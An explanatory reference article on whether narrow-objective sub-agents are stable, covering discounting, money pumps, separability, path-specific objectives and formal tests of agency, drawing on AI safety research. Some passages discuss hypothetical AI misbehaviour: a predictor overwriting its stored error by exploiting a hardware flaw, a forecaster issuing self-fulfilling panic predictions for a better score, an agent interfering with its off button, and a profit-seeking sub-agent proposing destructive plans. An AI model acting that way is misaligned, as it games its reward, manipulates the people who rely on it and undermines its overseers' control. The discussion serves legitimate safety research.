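# Are sub-agents with narrower objectives stable agents, or approximations of full agency?

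## What is a full agent, and what would make a narrower one stable?

In decision theory and AI research, an agent is a system that chooses actions for their results. A narrow agent has an objective that covers fewer times, variables or effects than the objective of some fuller agent. For example, a program in training to predict the next word of a text is scored only on that word, regardless of how its answer may affect the texts it sees later. A purchasing department may be told only to cut costs, while the cost of delays on the factory floor is charged to another budget. The fuller agent in that case is the firm. Some people consider only today when they make decisions, and the fuller agent is the same person considering her whole life.

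A sub-agent is a narrow agent that belongs to a larger system, called the whole, as a department belongs to a firm. One view is that such agents are a durable kind of agent, complete in their own way. Another is that they are full agents with something missing, in which case we would expect them to develop the missing part as they learn, reflect or compete. Anyone who gives a department or a program a narrow objective is assuming the first view is right.

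### Utility, reward and time

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or how to choose means to given ends. A utility function u gives each possible outcome o a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A probability function gives the chance p(o) that an action leads to that outcome. The action's expected utility is the sum of p(o) × u(o) over all outcomes, and the theory recommends the action with the highest sum.

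Suppose the purchasing department can buy a part for $100 from its regular supplier or for $90 from a rival that has a one-in-ten chance of delivering late, which would cost the factory $300. If the department's utility is the negative of the price, the rival is the better choice. For the firm, the rival's expected cost is $90 + 0.1 × $300 = $120, so the regular supplier is better. Both choices maximise expected utility, but for different utility functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes expected utility theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate, so under the theory a narrow utility function is as acceptable as a broad one.

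Time enters when decisions come in sequence. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing, and then acts again. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define the optimal policy, the best rule for turning a history into a next action, as the one with the highest expected total of rewards, often after discounting. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to how far off it is:

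value = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An agent is offered a reward of 1 now or 10 in five steps. If its discount factor γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth about 5.9 now, so the agent waits. If γ is 0.5, the later reward is worth only about 0.3, so the agent takes the 1. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, which is myopia in the strict sense.

Setting γ = 1 makes an agent weigh every moment equally, as a full agent might be expected to, but the sum of its rewards may then have no finite value. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever and a reward of 2 at every step forever both add up to infinity, so the totals no longer rank them. Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) makes the general point that the limit of no discounting is not always well defined. Full agency can therefore be hard to define even along its simplest dimension.

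### Money pumps

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is at least as good in every respect the agent cares about and better in at least one. Philosophers use the money pump to show that certain preferences lead an agent to choose a dominated strategy. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a professor who in 1955 has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much better. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. A dean who knows his preferences charges him $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the professor has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer.

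The professor can escape this pump if he knows which offers are coming, because he can reason backwards from the last one. He would accept it, so accepting the second would return him to the full professorship with the fees gone, which he likes less than the assistant post. He therefore stops after one swap. Gustafsson accepts this and changes the order of the offers. In the professor's case, the dean would first ask for $20 to settle the matter at once with the full professorship. If the professor refuses, he is offered the associate post, and if he refuses that, the assistant post. He would accept the assistant post at the last step, so at the middle step he would be choosing between associate and assistant, and he would choose associate. The opening choice is therefore between the associate post and the full professorship less $20. He prefers the latter, so even with perfect foresight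 he pays $20 for a contract he could have kept by refusing every offer.

Gustafsson uses arguments of this type to defend three of the four axioms behind expected utility theory, but finds only a near equivalent for the fourth, continuity. The theory still has serious rivals, since not everyone accepts how it treats infinite value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities or aversion to risk.

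An agent can have a narrow objective without being exploitable. The professor was exploitable because the professor's preferences ran in a circle. A department that always prefers the lower price has no such circle, so no series of offers will leave it paying more than it needed to, although the firm may lose a great deal through its purchases.

The person who decides for today is a less clear-cut case. If the value of a future reward shrinks by the same proportion with every unit of delay, as in the formula above, her ranking of two later rewards never changes just because time passes. Under almost any other discount curve, it can. Ainslie, in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, writes that a competitor can then repeatedly buy from her when her valuation dips and sell back when it rises. So the shape of her discount curve exposes her, however steep or shallow it is.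 Demski writes, more loosely, that an agent with steep discounting can be money-pumped by one with shallow discounting. That seems too strong when the discount rate is constant. Someone with a steep but constant rate may sell next year's income for very little, and a patient trader may grow rich on it, but by her own valuation she made a good sale, and she never pays for something she could have kept.

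### Full agency, seen from outside the world

Expected utility theory ranks actions once it is clear which results to count. Full agency is the more demanding ideal of choosing actions that best achieve one objective, counting all their effects over all time. In a comment on *Partial Agency*, AI researcher Rohin Shah illustrates this ideal with a learning process that sits outside the universe. The process runs the whole of history with the agent inside it, computes the reward at the end, uses the result to improve the agent, and repeats until the agent can't be improved further. Shah leaves out the discount factor. If the agent really does care less about later times, he includes that in the objective itself.

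A full agent would miss no channel, meaning any route by which a choice affects what the agent is scored on. One such channel is reputation in the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A learner that treats the other driver's behaviour as fixed ends up at a Nash equilibrium, where each strategy is the best reply to the other. But other drivers may know a driver's strategy and adapt to it, and Demski points out that the driver can then do better by going straight more often than a single round would justify. The equilibrium reasoning leaves out this effect of reputation, which a process that could rerun history would find.

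No process inside the world can work this way, because history runs once and can't be replayed. Demski's later post *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) describes this difficulty in terms of learning. A learner that can test whole strategies offline has a function to optimise, but one that learns as it goes may take the critical action at step 12, see the payoff at step 32, and be unable to tell which action produced it.

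Size is a further obstacle. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold every possible game in his head, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. Emmy is smaller than that world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate model of it. Alexei can also treat the game as a function from button presses to results, but Emmy's own decision is just another fact about her world. Shah adds that the environment might be hostile to a learner. For every learning process, one can describe an environment that predicts what the process will do and makes that the wrong thing to do.

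Work on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, helps show how much of this is a barrier in principle. AIXI is the best-developed formal model related to Shah's picture. It considers every computable environment and acts for the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it or a second AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter discuss a repair that uses a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that themselves consult the device. With this oracle, an AIXI-like agent can reason about a world that contains others of its kind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and proves that such agents can form consistent predictions of one another.

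That is progress on the problem of agents that contain models of each other, but not on the problem of size. Wyeth and Hutter say the serious limitation of the reflective version is that it still assumes unlimited computation, which Emmy does not have. Their survey also gives a reason to be careful with the word "short-sighted". One variant, Self-AIXI, plans only one step ahead but ranks that step by an estimate of all the reward that will follow. It therefore has a long horizon, the stretch of future whose consequences it counts, despite its short search.

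### Demski's change of mind

Demski coined "partial agency" for optimisation that excludes some time periods or some ways of influencing the outcome. In his central example, learning to predict, a good predictor adjusts its beliefs to fit the world but does not change the world to fit its beliefs, although that would also raise its score. He also counts a machine that does not interfere with its off button, since it forgoes one means of achieving its goal.

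He had long assumed that "all agents want to be full agents", presumably because an agent can usually achieve more of its goal by using every channel open to it. Evolution, competition and reflection should therefore all push agents toward full agency. An engineer who tries to keep an agent partial would be working against strong pressure and would probably fail.

It unsettled him that partial agency is sometimes exactly what one wants, and that in the predictor it looks nothing like a crude restriction. Partial agency also seems to be an ingredient of full agency, because even an agent with the broadest aims needs beliefs that follow the facts. It is also common in nature, which makes it odd to treat full agency as the default. He came to suspect that partial agency is the more real phenomenon, that full agency is an idealisation that may not hold up under close examination, and that ordinary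 learning rewards partial agency unless someone arranges otherwise. The series of posts that followed (2019) opens with the aim to "disassemble my concept of agency".

He claimed no proof, called his own distinction "probably confused", and left open that some framework might approach full agency in the limit. He also noted that a myopic agent might just have an unusual time preference. Shah's picture supports this, because it treats any pure preference for the present as part of the objective. The person who decides for today would then be a full agent with an unusual objective, provided she truly does not care about next month. If she does care but neglects it anyway, her choices leave out something her own objective requires.

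Shah was not persuaded that narrowness would last. He replied that a system that can reason could follow the same argument he had followed, and that if it is trying to maximise some simple function of the history of the universe, it should move towards full agency. His argument depends mostly on that condition. Such an objective gives an agent a reason to use every channel, but an agent whose objective really ends with the next word has no reason to care that it is missing anything. The disagreement is therefore about which objectives agents actually have, and reflection on the ideal cannot settle that.

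### What "stable" and "approximation" can mean

Both words in the title question cover several claims, and the division of them that follows is this reference's own.

"Stable" can mean that more of the training or selection that produced the agent would leave its objective as narrow as before. It can also mean that the agent would not choose to rewrite its objective or restrict its future choices, even if it could. Or it can mean that others cannot exploit the agent, in the sense that no sequence of offers leads it into a strategy that is dominated when judged by its own objective.

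An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. Training could hold the word predictor to its single word for as long as training lasts, regardless of the predictor's own view, if it has one. A person who spends every paycheck within days, and never learns from experience to stop, might on reflection gladly sign up for a savings plan that locks the money away. The purchasing department can't be money-pumped by its own measure, price, but a supplier who knows that it looks only at price can sell it poor parts all year. Whether that counts as exploitation depends on whether the loss is measured by the department's objective or the firm's.

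In one sense, a system approximates another if adding resources makes it behave more like the other. A chess program plays more like a perfect player when it searches eight moves deep instead of four, so it approximates one. A purchasing department with more analysts gets better at cutting costs, but this may take it further from what the firm would choose. In Demski and Garrabrant's extreme example, a sub-agent whose only task is to make money might propose plans that look merely profitable but would wreck the world for extra profit. Making that sub-agent more capable makes it more dangerous to the whole agent without making it more like the whole agent.

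The other sense concerns definition. Perhaps one can describe a narrow agent only as a full agent minus certain concerns. Demski considers the idea that partial agents are collections of full agents holding each other back, and finds a little truth in it, but objects that it makes full agency the basic notion. In *The Credit Assignment Problem* he instead describes full agency as the negation of partial agency. The word predictor supports his objection, since "give the next word as high a probability as the evidence supports" is a complete instruction and mentions no fuller agent. An adviser who must answer questions without steering the client's opinions is harder to describe that way, because the instruction makes sense only once someone has specified which influence the adviser must not use.

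## In what ways can an objective be narrower than that of the whole?

The person who decides for today gives no weight to later rewards, so her objective is narrow in time. The purchasing department's objective is narrow in scope, because it covers prices but not delays. An adviser may want exactly what the client wants but be barred from pursuing it by steering the client's opinions.

These limits can occur separately. A firm can tell its purchasing department to keep prices low for the next twenty years, which is a long horizon with a narrow scope. Limits on time and scope change which results the agent wants. A limit on channels changes only which ways of getting those results it considers, so the agent could still get more of what it wants through the effects it ignores.

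### Scope and separability

In the purchasing example, the firm did better with the regular supplier because the cheaper rival might deliver late. But if the warehouse holds enough spare parts to cover a delay, a late delivery does no harm and the firm does better with the rival. The firm's ranking of the two suppliers therefore depends on how many spare parts it has in stock.

Economists call the missing condition weak separability. A group of variables is weakly separable if the whole ranks the options within the group in the same order whatever happens outside it. The utility function of the whole can then take the form

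U(x, y) = F(v(x), y)

where x stands for the variables in the group, y for everything else, and F rises whenever v rises. The function v can serve as the part's own objective. A sub-agent that maximises v will make the choice the whole would have made from the same options, and it doesn't need to know y. The course notes *Homotheticity and Separability* call the ranking within such a group an induced preference order, since the part gets it from the whole. The condition is "weak" because y may still affect how much v matters. Good company may make every dish more enjoyable without changing which dish a diner prefers.

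Separability can also hold in only one direction. Suppose a restaurant guest rates steak with red wine at 10, steak with white at 6, fish with white at 5 and fish with red at 3. She prefers steak to fish with either wine, so a cook can choose her dish without asking what she is drinking. The waiter can't choose her wine without knowing the dish, because she prefers red with steak and white with fish.

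Much of this theory comes from the study of household budgets. A family may divide its income between food, housing and so on, and then spend each allotment without thinking about the others. The economists Robert Strotz and W. M. Gorman showed which separability conditions make this sensible. Uzawa and Goldman (1964), in *A Note on Separability in Demand Analysis*, worked out what three versions of separability imply for utility functions and for demand, so economists can check the assumption against what people buy. The book chapter *Separability* applies the same idea to decisions in general, where an agent may judge its options by one part of the world if this ranks them the same way as judging them by the whole.

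A firm can always give a department a narrow objective such as "pay the lowest price". Separability determines whether any objective over the department's own variables could match the firm's ranking. In the case of the two suppliers, no objective could match it without also including the state of the warehouse.

### Time and the weights on rewards

Demski followed *Partial Agency* with a notation for narrowness in time, which he called a generalized objective. Each decision n has its own function fₙ, and fₙ(i) is the weight that decision n puts on reward i. Strict myopia is then

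fₙ(i) = 1 if i = n, and 0 otherwise

and exponential discounting, with the discount factor γ, is

fₙ(i) = γⁱ⁻ⁿ for every reward i from n onwards.

Demski calls an objective myopic if no single set of weights f(i) can serve the decisions at every time n. Exponential discounting is not myopic by this test. Its weight γⁱ⁻ⁿ equals γⁱ divided by γⁿ, and γⁿ is constant within any one decision, so using the weights γⁱ for every decision leaves the rankings unchanged. With γ = 0.5, for example, Wednesday and Thursday have weights 1/4 and 1/8 in Monday's decision and 1/2 and 1/4 in Tuesday's, so Wednesday counts twice as much as Thursday in both.

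Strict myopia fails the test because the second reward must have no weight in the first decision but some weight in the second.

An agent is "myopic" in this sense if its weights shift as time passes, however far ahead it looks. Someone who plans decades ahead may therefore be myopic, while an agent with γ = 0.01, which barely looks past the next step, is not. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the example of an agent that buys a gym membership intending to exercise but then prefers to go home when the time comes. The paper cites proofs that only exponential discounting avoids such reversals. The word has other uses in economics. According to *Myopic Separability*, Strotz used it in 1956 for a plan that ignores the planner's later change of preferences, which also fits the gym example.

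The result about exponential discounting assumes that the agent applies the same curve at every age. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the curve change as the agent gets older, which allows other consistent agents. One appears in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015). It has a fixed lifetime and counts everything up to step m and nothing afterwards. If its horizon instead stays the same number of steps ahead, the agent is inconsistent.

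Suppose a manager always counts only the current month and the next two. In January she would rather have $1,000 in March than $10,000 in April, because she doesn't count April yet. In February she does, and she would rather wait for the $10,000. A manager whose contract ends in March ignores April in both months, so she never changes her mind. The second manager's objective is just as narrow, but it is dynamically consistent, meaning that her earlier and later preferences over the same choice agree.

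### Refused Pareto improvements

Under Demski's second definition, a myopic agent refuses some Pareto improvements, which here are changes that leave at least one moment of the agent better off and none worse off.

Suppose a visit to the gym takes effort worth −1 on the day and adds 1.5 in well-being the day after. The gym member gives today a weight of 1 and every later day a weight of 1/2. Going today is worth −1 + 0.75 = −0.25 to her, so she stays at home. A visit on any later day is worth −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25 to her now, so she hopes to go then. If she went every day for a week, the plan would be worth −0.25 + 6 × 0.25 = 1.25 to her on Monday, and at least as much on every other day. But she decides one day at a time, so she never goes.

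An agent that took every such improvement would behave as if it had one fixed set of weights, so Demski finds the two definitions compatible. The second is broader because it also covers gains that an agent passes up for reasons no set of weights can express. But Demski was dissatisfied with it because it describes a myopic agent only by what the agent fails to do, while the weights let him say what the agent is trying to achieve.

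The Pareto definition also has trouble with strict myopia. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. A strictly myopic agent presses it every time and does badly overall. But if there is a first episode, effects run only forward in time, and there are no ties, the agent never refuses a Pareto improvement. Under any other plan, the first episode that departs from the agent's behaviour is worse off, because the agent was already getting the most it could there.

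An exponential discounter with γ = 0.05 would also press the button, because 1 − 0.05 × 10 is still positive. Only one of these agents is myopic by Demski's first test, but both behave the same way at this button.

### Channels and the game of chicken

In the game of chicken, suppose both drivers get 0 if they swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither does, they crash and get −10 each. When one driver goes straight with probability p and the other with probability q, the first driver's expected payoff is

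p − q − 10pq.

When q = 0.1, the first driver's expected payoff is −0.1 whatever p is, so the first driver has no reason to change strategy. The same holds for the second driver when p = 0.1. This is the mixed equilibrium, in which each driver goes straight one time in ten and expects to lose 0.1.

Now suppose the second driver knows p and reacts to it. If p is above 0.1, the second driver does better by always swerving, so q falls to 0 and the first driver's payoff becomes p. The first driver then does best by always going straight, for a payoff of 1.

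The equilibrium leaves out p's effect on the payoff through q. *Partial Agency* compares this omission to a stop-gradient, an instruction used in training neural networks. Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, the rate at which the score changes with that parameter. The gradient for p has a direct part, 1 − 10q, and an indirect part from p's effect on q. A stop-gradient treats q as a constant and so deletes the indirect part. At q = 0.1 the direct part is zero, so training leaves the driver with a payoff of −0.1, even though a payoff of 1 is possible.

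A driver gets the payoff of 1 only if the opponent gives way. If both drivers go straight, each expecting the other to give way, each loses 10. Using an extra channel helps an agent only if it correctly predicts how the other side will react.

When the same drivers meet repeatedly, the missing channel can look like a short horizon, because building a reputation means taking risks now for later gains. But if an opponent can read a driver's strategy before the first round, the gain is immediate and a longer horizon adds nothing. *Myopia Mythology* describes agents with a long horizon and a missing channel. They cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but betray their partner when there is only one round. In each round of this game, a player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

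Decision theorists disagree about a similar channel. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, so it takes the copy's move as given and recommends betrayal. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperation because it counts what an act is evidence for, and the agent's cooperation is good evidence that its copy will cooperate too. Because causal decision theory takes the copy's move as given, *Partial Agency* places it nearer to partial agency than evidential decision theory.

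### Predictions that make themselves true

A predictor could give a poor answer now to make later questions easier. Strict myopia removes this incentive by giving later scores no weight. But Demski notes that a strictly myopic predictor can still gain from a self-fulfilling prediction, because it raises the score for that same prediction.

Suppose depositors read a forecaster's estimate of the chance that their bank will fail tomorrow. If the estimate is 5%, they stay calm and the bank fails with probability 5%. If it is 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 99%. Both forecasts are accurate. A common scoring rule gives the forecaster the logarithm of the probability assigned to whatever then happens, so among accurate forecasts, more confident ones have higher expected scores. The expected score is about −0.20 for the 5% forecast and −0.06 for the 99%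 forecast. A strictly myopic forecaster who understands the depositors will announce 99% to get a higher score for that one day, even though this almost guarantees that the bank will fail.

With a stop-gradient, the forecaster takes the depositors' behaviour as fixed, so the best forecast is 5% while they are calm and 99% during a run. Either forecast can sustain itself, like an equilibrium in the game of chicken, but the forecaster has no reason to move the depositors from one state to the other. Evan Hubinger, the AI safety researcher whose notion of myopia prompted *Partial Agency*, is not very concerned about such self-fulfilling predictions, as long as the predictor doesn't choose among them to serve some hidden aim.

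Wei Dai raised a different case in the comments on *Partial Agency*. A trained predictor might end up optimizing the number in the memory cell where the computer stores its error. It could then produce an output that overwrites the number by exploiting a flaw in the computer, again without optimizing for later rewards. Demski agreed that myopia is not enough to guarantee that a predictor fits its beliefs to the world rather than the world to its beliefs, though he thought it helped a lot.

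### Objectives over outputs

Hubinger responds to these cases by looking at what the objective is about. If it concerns states of the world, such as a low number in a memory cell, the agent has a reason to use any means of bringing about that state, and he thinks such an objective turns into full agency too easily. If it concerns the agent's own experience, the agent might gather resources to run simulations of itself having the experience it wants. He therefore prefers an objective over outputs, which scores the answer itself and ignores its effects. He doesn't think these three kinds of objective are the only possible ones.

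One example is an agent that aims to write whatever a human would write at this point. It can compare possible answers with its picture of a human author without considering what readers will do. Another commenter added that "output" has to mean the mathematical result that the agent's code defines. If it meant the physical contents of a memory cell, an objective over outputs would also be an objective over states of the world.

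Demski objected that any goal over states can be rewritten as a goal over outputs. Let U(s) be the value of state s and P(s | a) the probability that output a leads to it. Then

V(a) = the sum of P(s | a) × U(s) over all states

gives every output a number, and an agent that maximises V does exactly what an agent that maximises U would do. The bank forecaster could work from a table that lists −0.20 beside "5%" and −0.06 beside "99%". The table mentions only outputs, and the forecaster would still announce 99%.

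Demski supposed that Hubinger meant to allow only simple functions of the output. Hubinger replied that simplicity was not quite the right measure, and that the function should not go through the output's consequences. This excludes the forecaster's table only because of how someone arrived at the numbers, and an identical table produced in another way would pass. Hubinger's condition therefore applies to how an agent works out its scores, so an observer who sees only its choices can't check it. *Open Problems with Myopia* makes the more general point that any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic utility function. The post therefore locates myopia in how a system thinks, but says it is still unclear exactly what thinking myopically consists of.

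### Path-specific objectives

If a designer can specify which channel an agent should ignore, they can exclude effects through that channel from the objective. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this for "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, which deliberate action can easily harm and for which a good reward is hard to specify. The designer draws a causal diagram and removes the arrows through which the agent's action affects the delicate part. The agent then scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would under a default action. The idea generalises Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal for maximising a quantity while ignoring effects through a chosen channel.

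In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

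The objective doesn't require the agent to leave the person where they are, so if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that acts at random a tenth of the time and so sometimes pushes by mistake. When they counted each push as a loss of 11, this version averaged 0.9, compared with 1 for the reliable agent and −1 for the ordinary agent.

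The adviser's instruction can now be stated exactly, but the designer must supply the full reward, the causal diagram and the default action. The narrow agent is therefore, by construction, a fuller agent with some paths removed. The designer also has to estimate what would have happened to the delicate part. When effects extend over more than one step, experiments alone can't provide that estimate, and the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

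An agent with no incentive to influence something may influence it anyway. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a system that recommends articles to users who grow more interested in the topics they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often. The method therefore makes an agent safe only if side effects on the delicate part of the environment are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability, but it is a property of the environment, not of the agent's objective. A stable part can withstand side effects and still be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. They think stability is a reasonable assumption for parts that can be isolated, such as the code that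 computes a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, as political preferences may.

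## When does a part of a system count as an agent with an objective of its own?

When designers give an agent a path-specific objective, they know what the agent pursues because they wrote the objective. Many parts of larger systems have no written objective or don't follow the one they were given, so an observer has to work out whether each part has an objective at all.

A thermostat, a value estimator and a company's purchasing department are each part of a larger system. The thermostat switches on a building's heating when the temperature falls below a set point. The value estimator belongs to a learning program. It predicts how much reward each available action will bring, and the rest of the program uses these predictions to choose an action. Most people would call the purchasing department an agent, hesitate over the value estimator and dismiss the idea that the thermostat is one. The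 main criteria for agency agree only partly with these reactions and with each other.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated the question as one about prediction. An observer can take the physical stance and predict a system's behavior from its materials and the laws of physics, or take the design stance and predict it from how the system was designed to work. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. According to *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022), the intentional stance is justified when it improves on the predictions of the physical stance.

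*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola a falling stone follows, whereas someone who supposed that the stone wants to reach the ground would still have to explain that path. Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance. The purchasing department supports it easily, since nobody could predict its orders from the physics of its staff, but the prediction that it will take the lower bid is usually right. A well-trained value estimator's output is far easier to predict by assuming it will be close to the average reward than by working from the network's internal numbers.

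Some writers object that a thermostat behaves as if it were an agent without being one. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) belongs to a research programme on such "as-if" agency, based on the view that thermostats are worth studying even if these writers are right. An as-if description is often enough for a part with a narrow objective. A building manager who wants to know what the thermostat will do tonight needs a good prediction, whether or not the thermostat is really an agent.

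### Agents and devices

Dennett's test leaves open how much better the predictions must be. Orseau and colleagues turn it into a probability by comparing two explanations of a system's behaviour. In the "device" explanation, the system follows a rule from inputs to outputs. In the "agent" explanation, it chooses outputs that serve a goal, with occasional mistakes. If both explanations start out equally likely, then

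P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over a set of possible goals, and D is its probability averaged over a set of possible rules.

In one test of this method, a triangle moved through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as likely as the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was nearly 300 million times as likely as the agent explanation. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because few rules would have got it there at all.

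The results depend on which explanations the observer considers. A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device, although one might say that it wanted to avoid walls. The only goals considered were reaching each of the four balloons, so the test showed only that following walls is a poor way to reach a balloon. Another triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It counted as an agent if the observer allowed for changes of goal, and as a device otherwise.

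The thermostat is on what Orseau and colleagues call the knife edge, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the set point". The department is there too if it only compares two quoted prices. If it also haggles, times its orders and splits them to get discounts, its rules take longer to describe than its goal. The value estimator resembles another of their examples, the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo, which can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the goal of winning at Go takes one line to state.

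Even this advantage is limited, because an observer with unlimited computing power can include, among the possible rules, a program that takes any goal and plans for it. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that program to the description, however complicated the agent's behaviour is. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising explanations for the computing time they use, which weakens this effect. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective, because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

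### The causal criterion

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. If a rock is just the right size to block a pipe, its behaviour perfectly fits the goal of stopping the water, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

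They turn the definition into a procedure for finding agents by experiment. In the case of the purchasing department, it works like this:

1. List the variables, such as the choice of supplier, the price paid and the delay. Give each a second variable for its mechanism, the rule by which it depends on its causes. The mechanism of the choice is the department's buying policy, and the mechanism of the price is the suppliers' price lists.
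2. Change one variable at a time while holding all the others fixed, and draw an arrow from it to each variable that responds.
3. Look at each arrow between two mechanisms, such as the one from the price lists to the buying policy. Mark it as "terminal" if the policy still responds to the price lists when the price has no further effects, but stops responding when the choice of supplier has no effects.
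4. Label the variable at the receiving end of a terminal arrow a decision and the one at the sending end a utility, meaning something the agent cares about for its own sake. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

Suppose the rival supplier raises its price from $90 to $110, and the department switches to the regular supplier, which charges $100. Then suppose the rival returns to $90 but delivers late half the time instead of one time in ten, and the department knows this but still buys from the rival. The department is then an agent whose objective includes price but not delay. If the manager's bonus depends on prices, a further experiment could remove that dependence. If the manager then stops caring about prices, they were a means to the bonus.

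The thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the device on in the cold if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But engineers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat trained programs the same way. A program that has stopped learning will not adapt when its actions start to have different effects, but the training process would have produced a different program if those effects had been present during training. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that makes them.

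A value estimator that is still learning passes. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design in which an "actor" chooses an action A and a "critic" estimates the reward for each action. If R is the actual reward and Q(A) the critic's estimate for the chosen action, the critic's objective is

−(R − Q(A))²

which is highest when the estimate is exactly right. The actor's objective is Q(A) itself. If the effects of the actions change, the critic revises its estimates. The actor responds only to the critic, so if someone holds the critic's estimates fixed, the actor carries on as before. The procedure therefore finds two agents. One wants accuracy and the other wants a high estimate, and neither has the reward itself as its objective.

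Together, though, the actor and critic pursue the reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that an analyst who treats the critic as the only agent, and the actor as a piece of machinery, could wrongly conclude that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward, because the critic's only objective is accuracy. A coarser diagram that leaves out the critic and shows only actions, their results and rewards contains a single agent that maximises reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both the two-agent and the one-agent diagram as accurate.

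### A measure of goal-directedness

The causal criterion classifies a system as either an agent or not an agent. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure goal-directedness by degree, which is closer to Dennett's idea that a goal is worth ascribing to the extent that it helps with prediction. They also considered the division into variables and mechanisms arbitrary, because the same model of a mouse looking for cheese contains an agent only if someone labels the mechanisms.

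Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, starts from a candidate utility function. For a single decision, it assumes that the system picks each option d with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of d)

and is otherwise as random as possible. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best option. The measure uses whichever β best predicts the actual behaviour and compares the result with blind guessing:

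MEG = average of log(predicted probability of the choice made) − log(1/n)

where n is the number of options. For a series of decisions, the expected utilities take later choices into account and the scores add up.

In the simplest example, the cheese is to the left or the right of the mouse. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options. At that score, each choice is twice as likely if the mouse has the goal as it is if the mouse chooses by coin toss. One such choice is weak evidence, but ten in a row favour the goal over the coin toss by about 1,000 to 1.

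The measure can also compare a narrow objective with a broad one. Suppose the purchasing department always takes the lower of two prices, and this choice also has the lower total cost for the firm in eight orders out of ten. If the department can see both the price and the total cost, and the differences between suppliers are always the same size, it scores 0.69 for price and 0.19 for total cost. Minimizing price therefore explains its behavior better than minimizing total cost.

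A system scores zero for anything it can't affect, and rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score. A system that always picks the worst option scores as high as one that always picks the best, because neither result is likely to happen by chance.

MEG gives a working thermostat a high score for the goal of keeping the room near the set point. It also gives a thermostat stuck in the "on" position the highest possible score, for the goal of making the room as hot as possible. By the causal criterion, neither thermostat is an agent, because neither would adapt if the heater began to cool the room. A trained value estimator still gets a high MEG score as long as its predictions remain accurate, but by the causal criterion it stopped being an agent when it stopped learning.

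### Boundaries and frames

The thermostat was an agent only if its engineers counted as part of it. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices of this kind. They start from four conditions in the philosophical literature: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. In their view, an observer must make a choice before applying each condition, and these choices together form a reference frame.

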